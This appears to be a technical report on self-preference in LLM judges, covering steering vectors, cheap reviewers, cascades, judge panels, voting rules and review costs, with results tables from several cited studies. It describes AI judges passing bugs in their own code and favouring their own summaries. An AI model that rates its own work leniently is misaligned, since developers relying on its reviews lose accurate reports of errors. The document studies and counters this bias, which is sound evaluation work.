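If a judge votes for its own summary 100 times and is right in 80, it would be right in only about 30 with the averaged vector and hidden authors. It would be right in about 62 with the optimised vector and hidden authors, and in about 81 with fine-tuning. The averaged vectors seem mostly to make the judge vote for the other summary, regardless of which is better. Fine-tuning had the best balance, but the researchers trained the model on all the examples, so it may do worse on new articles.

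Even the 97% figure is doubtful. When people checked the majority's verdicts, they agreed with 80.2% overall but with only 43.8% in the cases that counted as unjustified self-preference. So in more than half of those cases, people thought Llama's own summary was better, and reversing its vote made the verdict worse.

The experiment also can't show whether recognition or belief causes the bias, because the researchers built the vectors from biased and unbiased verdicts without separating the two causes. And steering requires access to the model's activations, which a developer can get with an open model like Llama but not with one that a company offers only through its own service, such as GPT-5 or Claude.

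### What the cause means for each remedy

Checkable criteria counter both causes of self-preference if a program does the checking. If a model checks them by reading the code, both causes can still affect the verdict, and a generator that writes its own criteria can build its own mistaken beliefs into them.

Scoring item by item should do more to reduce self-preference that comes from recognising one's own text than self-preference that comes from sharing its beliefs. A narrow question may keep a familiar style from affecting the verdict, but a model's belief that $3.33 is the right share for every diner will affect its answer to each question about the shares.

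Review by a different model removes self-recognition as a cause of self-preference, because the reviewer didn't write the text. It removes the effect of shared beliefs only where the two models' beliefs differ, and models from different companies often make the same mistakes.

If a developer has to use the same model to write and review code, removing labels takes almost no effort, and having another model rewrite the code takes only a little more. To test whether this disguise works, the developer can collect functions in which the generator left known bugs and have a second model rewrite them with the bugs intact. Running the functions' tests on both versions confirms that they fail in the same way. The generator then reviews each version in a new session, and so does an unrelated model, in case the rewriting made the bugs easier for any reviewer to see. If the generator's false-pass rate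 falls clearly more than the unrelated model's, the disguise is worth using. If the generator keeps passing the same bugs, it probably shares the mistaken belief behind them, and another rewrite won't help.

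## Cheaper reviewers, panels and what each remedy costs

A reviewer that doesn't share the generator's mistake about rounding could catch the missing cent even if it cost a tenth as much to run. Some researchers therefore favour cheap outside reviewers. A smaller model with different training may catch mistakes that the generator repeats when it reviews itself, and a panel of several such models voting together can cost less than one expensive self-review. Others object that a weak reviewer misses errors that take skill to find. A small model may avoid the generator's mistake about rounding but still fail to work out what the function returns for three diners, and so miss the error.

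### A cheap reviewer looking for errors

Song's experiment with planted errors included one cheap reviewer, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. It reported fewer problems than the other models, and a slightly larger share of them matched planted errors:

| Reviewer | Precision | Recall | F1 | Failed sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with the request | 35.1% | 20.0% | 24.0% | 1 of 90 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, without the request | 34.2% | 23.9% | 27.0% | 8 of 90 |
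| Claude, new session, without the request | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% | 0 of 90 |
| GPT-5.4, without the request | 27.5% | 39.8% | 32.1% | 1 of 90 |

Flash had the highest precision of any reviewer and, when given the request, the lowest recall. On average, it found about one of the five errors planted in each piece. It did almost as well as Claude on internal contradictions (33% against 37%) but much worse on factual errors (35% against 48%).

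Problems listed in a Flash review are therefore worth reading, but an empty review is very weak evidence that the work is sound. Flash suits quick checks on a draft that somebody will review again, but not a final check before release. It also accounted for 9 of the 14 failed cross-model sessions, so a script that calls it has to distinguish failed reviews from empty ones to avoid treating a crash as approval.

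A cheap reviewer might still be useful as a second opinion. If two reviews find shares $r_1$ and $r_2$ of the errors, and $J$ is the number found by both divided by the number found by either, then together they find

$$\frac{r_1+r_2}{1+J}$$

Song's average overlap between Claude and Flash was 36.5%, so the two together would catch about (27.1 + 20.0) / 1.365, or 35%, of the errors. The same calculation gives about 36% for two reviews by Claude and 45% for one by Claude and one by GPT-5.4. These figures are rough because they combine averages, but they suggest that adding a review by a cheaper outside model helps about as much as repeating the self-review. That is a reasonable result for a cheaper model, but a smaller benefit than its supporters hope for.

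The cheap model, Flash, did relatively better on news articles. Over three reviews of each article, Flash found 51.2% of the known errors and Claude found 55.8%, but Flash had the higher F1 score (23.8% against 20.7%). However, there were only 12 articles, and Flash is the only cheap model in the study. It is also from an older generation than GPT-5.4, so the gap between them doesn't reflect price alone.

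### Small judges with a narrower task

Flash had to find problems without being told where to look. Small models do better when they only have to decide whether a text meets one stated criterion, which is an easier task.

*Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) compared cheap judges of proofs with two expensive ones, Claude Opus and Gemini. On 200 pass-or-fail verdicts, the best cheap judges agreed with humans as often as the expensive ones did, to within 5 percentage points. Running three cheap judges, or one of them three times, cost between $0.96 and $2.13 for all 200 verdicts, while Opus cost 15 to 34 times as much. The expensive judges did better on graded scores, where their correlation with human scores was 0.70 to 0.72, compared with 0.62 to 0.68 for the cheap ones.

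*SLMJury* (2026) reached a similar conclusion from a broader test of small judges. Reliable evaluation didn't require a large proprietary model, but no small model was good at every kind of judging. A good result on one task may not carry over to another, so a developer has to test a small judge on the task at hand.

Even smaller models can work if researchers read their internal activations instead of asking for a written verdict. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a probe, a simple classifier that predicts from a model's activations whether an answer meets a criterion. A probe on a 1.7-billion-parameter model gave a better training reward than an 8-billion-parameter judge that wrote out its verdicts, and took far less time. But the researchers trained the probes to reproduce GPT-4o's verdicts, not human ones. If GPT-4o is lenient towards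 its own answers, a probe trained this way could learn the same leniency, so a small judge isn't necessarily independent.

None of these results concerns self-preference directly. A judge that is accurate on average can still miss most of the failures that matter, as Gemma 3 4B did on IFEval. Before relying on a cheap judge, a developer should measure how often it passes outputs from the generator that are known to have failed.

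### Cheap first, expensive when in doubt

A cheap judge could also handle the easy verdicts and pass the uncertain ones to an expensive model. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tested this arrangement, called a cascade, in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*. They used two very cheap "decision models", Jev from TypeSafe and Decider from Perplexity. These models read an answer and a list of criteria and return a probability for each permitted verdict, without writing any text.

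The researchers collected 5,003 verdicts on criteria that people had already judged, covering chemistry answers, medical replies, essays and dialogues. They compared the decision models with three LLM judges from the cheaper ranges of OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. The LLM judges cost 16 to 357 times as much as the decision models, yet each decision model was significantly less accurate in at most 6 of 27 comparisons. Jev judged the whole collection for about six cents.

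The cascades saved money but hardly improved accuracy. Even when the researchers chose the best cut-off for "uncertain" after seeing the results, no cascade beat the best single judge by more than 2.7 percentage points. Using a more expensive second judge didn't help either.

The two kinds of judge made the same mistakes. On Jev's most confident errors, 96.0% of the LLM judges' verdicts repeated the error, compared with about 50% if their errors had been independent. A second judge could therefore correct little, because it was rarely right where the first was wrong. Some of the shared errors may come from the human labels, because raters can follow conventions that the criteria don't state. Even so, a cascade is better seen as a way to get the same accuracy for less money.

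A cascade is riskier when the generator is the first judge, because a bug of its own that it confidently approves never reaches the second judge. A developer using a cascade to save money should put a program or a different model first.

### Three small judges against GPT-4

*Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) helped make panels popular. The researchers, at the AI company Cohere, replaced GPT-4 with three smaller judges: Cohere's Command R, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku and OpenAI's GPT-3.5. Each judge worked alone, and the researchers combined the results by voting or averaging.

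On three sets of factual questions, the judges compared answers with a reference answer. The table shows each judge's agreement with human annotators, corrected for chance, so that 1 is perfect:

| Judge | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.627 | 0.841 | 0.830 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.749 | 0.894 | 0.873 |
| Panel of three | 0.763 | 0.906 | 0.867 |

The panel beat GPT-4 on all three datasets, but Haiku alone did almost as well, and slightly better on HotpotQA. GPT-4's low score on Natural Questions was partly due to the prompt. When Verga and colleagues told it not to overthink, its agreement rose from 0.627 to 0.725. The experiment is therefore better evidence that GPT-4 was a poor choice for this task than that three judges are much better than one.

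The panel seemed to reduce bias. On one set of harder questions, the gap between its accuracy scores and the human ones varied less from model to model than any single judge's did. Its standard deviation was 2.2 points, compared with 6.1 for GPT-3.5. On another set, each model that also served as a judge got its most generous score from itself, a pattern that using several judges should weaken.

The paper's panel of three small judges was seven to eight times cheaper than GPT-4 Turbo, depending on how much the judges wrote. At the time, a million input tokens (the word fragments by which developers charge) cost $1.25 for all three judges together and $10 for GPT-4 Turbo. A million output tokens cost $4.25 and $30, respectively. Those prices and models are long out of date. The saving came from using small models rather than from using a panel, which always costs more than its cheapest member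 alone.

### What a vote does to self-preference

Pombal and colleagues tested a panel against self-preference more directly. They combined the largest judge from each of five families by majority vote, then calculated the self-preference ratio again, with the panel's verdicts in place of each member's own:

| Member | IFEval: alone | IFEval: panel | LiveCodeBench: alone | LiveCodeBench: panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
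| GPT-5 | 1.47 | 1.10 | 20.15 | 4.18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.78 | 1.29 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.12 | 0.97 | 1.34 | 0.48 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.08 | 1.08 | 1.03 | 0.41 |
| Qwen3 235B | 1.30 | 1.19 | 0.83 | 0.95 |

On LiveCodeBench, the ratio fell significantly for every member except Qwen, which hadn't favoured itself to begin with. On IFEval, none of the changes was statistically significant, though there was much less bias to remove.

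GPT-5's remaining ratio of 4.18 means that the panel was still about four times as likely to pass a failed test in GPT-5's code as in code by unrelated models. GPT-5's own vote cannot explain all of that, because a majority needs three votes out of five, so at least two other judges must also have missed each of these bugs. Part of the remainder is probably because GPT-5's bugs are harder to spot. Similarly, the panel's ratio for Gemma is well below 1, and since the panel has no obvious reason to be biased against Gemma, its bugs may just be easier to see. Replacing GPT-5 with an unrelated judge of similar ability and repeating the vote would show how much GPT-5's own vote contributes.

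Shared errors may account for more of the remainder. The five judges tended to miss the same failures, and a majority vote can't correct a mistake that most judges make.

Pombal and colleagues' regression doesn't support their view that the improvement came mainly from including accurate judges and, to a lesser extent, from mixing families. They estimated how self-preference varied with a panel's size, number of families and average accuracy across all 2,497 panels of two to six members that twelve judges can form. The coefficient on accuracy is positive on both benchmarks, so panels of more accurate judges had more self-preference. On LiveCodeBench, an extra 10 percentage points of accuracy went with a ratio about 1.8 higher. GPT-5 probably accounts for much of this, because it was both the most accurate judge and the one with by far the highest ratio.

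A more basic problem with the regression is that its outcome is the average of the members' individual ratios, which would be the same whether or not anyone combined their votes. The regression therefore can't show which panels reduce bias by voting. To find out, the researchers would need to calculate the majority verdicts of each of the 2,497 panels and measure the panel's own ratio. The before-and-after figures in the table don't have this flaw, and they are the reason to think panels help.

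### How many opinions a panel really contains

The standard argument for panels is Condorcet's jury theorem (1785). If every juror is right more often than not and their errors are independent, a majority becomes more reliable as jurors are added. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how far LLM judges depart from that ideal.

Nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, read pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and the majority label counted as correct. The number of independent judges that a panel is worth depends on $k$, the number of judges, and $\bar\phi$, the average correlation between the errors of two judges:

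$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\phi}$$

The correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18 independent ones. By the same formula, three judges are worth about 1.7, and no number of judges with that correlation can be worth more than 2.6.

The panel of nine judges reached 72.0% accuracy by majority vote, and the best single judge, Qwen3-32B, reached 71.8%. Independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94% by majority vote. On two other sets of sentences, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. Even when all nine judges agreed, as they did on 319 of 1,000 pairs, 9.1% of their answers were wrong.

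Comparing panels with the best judge is a little unfair, because a developer doesn't know in advance which judge will be best. The best judge was Qwen on the first set and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the second. The average judge on the first set was right 67.5% of the time, so a panel was safer than a judge picked at random. Kohli also included many pairs on which people disagreed, and some of the "errors" may be reasonable readings that several models share.

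*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found the same problem with ten open-weight judges, which were equivalent to 3.51 independent ones. Varying the model family, prompt style or training seed did not eliminate their shared errors. Counting each vote as separate evidence therefore leads to overconfidence. In samples of 100 comparisons, a test that treated all the votes as independent found a significant difference 79% of the time, while a test that counted each comparison once did so 52% of the time.

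### Choosing and reweighting the judges

A panel could leave out weaker judges. In *Auto-PRE*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) select judges with an exam that needs no human labels. It tests whether a candidate gives the same verdict when two answers swap places, prefers a relevant answer to a better-written one that misses the question, and is more confident about easy comparisons than hard ones. The exam costs less than a dollar, compared with about $115 for a version that uses human labels.

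The researchers tested the selected panels on comparisons between GPT-3.5 and ChatGLM2-6B, a small model from the Chinese developer Zhipu. They looked only at cases where people had preferred ChatGLM or called a tie, and counted how often each method still chose GPT-3.5:

| Judges | Summaries | Open-ended questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 83.6% | 87.9% |
| All seven candidates | 68.2% | 84.9% |
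| Panel selected by the automatic exam | 65.5% | 74.2% |
| Panel selected with human labels | 77.3% | 71.2% |

On summaries, most of the improvement came from using a panel, and selecting its members by exam added little. On the questions, the exam lowered the rate noticeably, but it selected a panel of only two models, GPT-4 and ChatGLM-Pro. ChatGLM-Pro is related to ChatGLM2-6B, so the lower rate may reflect two family biases partly cancelling out rather than fair judging. All the rates remained high, and the percentages seem to be based on roughly a hundred verdicts or fewer per column.

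*UDA* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) keeps every judge but adjusts how much each verdict counts. Ten models judge one another's answers in pairs, and each judge's verdicts produce a table of Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. A small neural network adjusts each verdict's effect on the ratings according to how closely each answer resembles the judge's own answer to the same question. The researchers trained the network without human labels, by rewarding adjustments that brought the judges' ratings closer to their collective average.

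On 100 new prompts, the adjustment reduced the disagreement between judges by 63.4% and raised the average judge's correlation with human ratings from 0.65 to 0.81. But averaging the ten judges' original ratings gave a correlation of 0.89, so a developer who already has all ten sets can do better by averaging them. The adjustment may be more useful for improving a single judge's ratings when the others are too expensive to run every time.

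The same study shows that agreement among judges can be a misleading sign of quality. When Zhang, Wang and colleagues removed the information about the judge's own answer, the judges agreed with one another even more, but their correlation with human ratings fell to 0.51, lower than with no adjustment. The researchers call this a "false consensus".

Reweighting also can't supply a correct verdict that none of the judges gave. Kohli tried established ways of giving better judges more weight, even using the correct answers to set the weights, and closed at most 11% of the gap between the real panel and an independent one. Human labels help by showing which errors the judges share. But Kohli cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues that if a judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates, no correction for its bias can cut the number of human labels needed by more than half.

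### When reviewers disagree

A panel of reviewers needs a rule for combining their verdicts on each criterion. Under the strictest rule, a single objection fails the criterion. Under majority voting, two objections from three reviewers fail it. Under the most permissive rule, it fails only if every reviewer objects.

Suppose (with invented numbers) that each of three reviewers misses 40% of real failures and wrongly objects to 10% of the criteria that an output meets. In the first column of results, the reviewers miss failures independently. In the second, all three miss the same 20% of failures because of a shared blind spot, and each independently misses a quarter of the rest, for the same total of 40%. The correlation between any two reviewers' misses is then about 0.38, close to the one Kohli measured.

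| Rule | Failures missed, independent | Failures missed, shared blind spot | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 40% | 40% | 10% |
| Any objection counts | 6% | 21% | 27% |
| Majority | 35% | 33% | 3% |
| All must object | 78% | 66% | 0.1% |

(The false alarms are independent in every case.)

Majority voting among three reviewers mainly removes false alarms. It catches few extra failures, because two reviewers have to notice the same one. Failing a criterion whenever any reviewer objects catches far more, but much of that benefit disappears when the reviewers miss the same failures. It also raises false alarms on more than a quarter of the criteria an output meets, or about three per review when the output meets all 12.

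The rules also differ in how much damage a biased reviewer can do. If one objection is enough to flag a bug, a generator that approves its own bug can't cancel another reviewer's objection. Under majority vote, the generator can decide a close vote. If all reviewers must object, it can block every report of its own bugs, which makes this the worst rule for a panel that includes the generator. A developer who uses a majority vote should leave out the generator and, if possible, other models from the same family.

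*Vibe Coding on Trial* (2026) applies the strictest rule, accepting a database query only when every judge in a committee approves it. This makes sense where running a bad query is much worse than rejecting a good one. A majority vote may be better for a report, where a false alarm takes up an editor's time and a missed error is easy to correct later. If a program can check objections, for example by running a test, a developer can let a single judge's objection count and then filter out many of the false alarms.

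Reviewers who list problems usually follow the strictest rule implicitly, because the developer reads every list. The gain from extra reviewers shrinks quickly here too. In Song's first run, adding Gemini 2.5 Pro to Claude and GPT-5.4 raised the number of planted errors found from 85 to only 87.

### What one review costs

Suppose an LLM critic checks a 6,000-token document against 12 criteria. The instructions take 400 tokens and each criterion takes 50, so a prompt containing everything has 7,000 tokens. A verdict on one criterion, with a short explanation, takes 100 tokens, and an overall verdict takes 200.

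Prices change often, so the example uses invented round numbers, which a developer can replace with providers' current prices. The expensive model costs $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, and the cheap model costs a tenth as much.

| Method | Calls | Input tokens | Output tokens | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One overall verdict, expensive model | 1 | 7,000 | 200 | 4.0¢ |
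| All 12 criteria in one call, expensive model | 1 | 7,000 | 1,200 | 6.5¢ |
| One call per criterion, expensive model | 12 | 77,400 | 1,200 | 41.7¢ |
| One call per criterion, with caching | 12 | 77,400 | 1,200 | 10.0¢ |
| All 12 in one call, cheap outside model | 1 | 7,000 | 1,200 | 0.65¢ |
| All 12 in one call, three cheap models | 3 | 21,000 | 3,600 | 1.95¢ |
| All 12 in one call, three expensive models | 3 | 21,000 | 3,600 | 19.5¢ |

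Separate calls are expensive because the model reads the whole document 12 times. Prompt caching removes most of that cost. The provider stores its processing of the start of a prompt and charges less when a later prompt begins with the same text. The table assumes that stored tokens are billed at a tenth of the normal price and that storing them is free, although some providers charge for storage.

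To benefit from caching, a developer has to put the instructions and the document first and the criterion last. The other calls also have to wait until the provider has stored the text from the first. With caching, the 12 calls cost about one and a half times as much as a single call for all the criteria, instead of more than six times as much. Rao and Callison-Burch likewise note that separate calls raise the cost far less than they raise the number of requests. Caching doesn't help a panel of models from three companies in the same way, because each company has to process the document at least once.

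The extra calls can make verdicts more accurate. *RubricEval* found separate verdicts more reliable than judging a full list in one pass, and reasoning before each verdict more reliable still. But Pombal and colleagues found slightly more self-preference with one criterion per call, so the extra spending doesn't buy impartiality. Reasoning can also cost more than everything else. Writing 1,000 tokens of reasoning in each of the 12 calls adds 30 cents, which caching can't reduce.

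Using an equally priced model from another company as the reviewer, instead of the generator, costs no more, but it may mean sending confidential work to a second company. Decision models cost almost nothing. Rao and Callison-Burch give prices of $0.042 per million input tokens for Jev and $0.02 for Decider, with free output, so either could judge all 12 criteria for about three hundredths of a cent or less. They return no explanations, so a developer learns that a criterion has failed but not why.

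For a single document, people's time matters far more than any of these prices. The successful cross-model reviews in Song's experiment averaged nearly four false alarms each, though some of these may have been real problems that nobody had planted. If a programmer paid $60 an hour spends three minutes on each, one review wastes about $11 of their time, more than 150 times the 6.5 cents for the expensive model. A cheaper reviewer saves six cents, which isn't worth even one more false alarm. The price difference matters more in model training, where a million such reviews would cost $65,000 with the expensive model and $6,500 with the cheap one.

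The most useful figure would be the cost per real error found, but Song cannot give it because token counts were recorded only for the Gemini reviewers. Even that figure could mislead, because it ignores how serious each error is. A reviewer that finds one bug for 0.65 cents has a lower cost per error than one that finds two for 6.5 cents, but the second reviewer may be the better choice if the extra bug would lose customers' money.

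With checkable criteria, by contrast, most of the cost is in writing the tests. A program can then run 120,000 bill-splitting cases for almost nothing. Half an hour of the same programmer's time costs $30, which is a lot for one function but only three cents per output when a thousand outputs share the same criteria.
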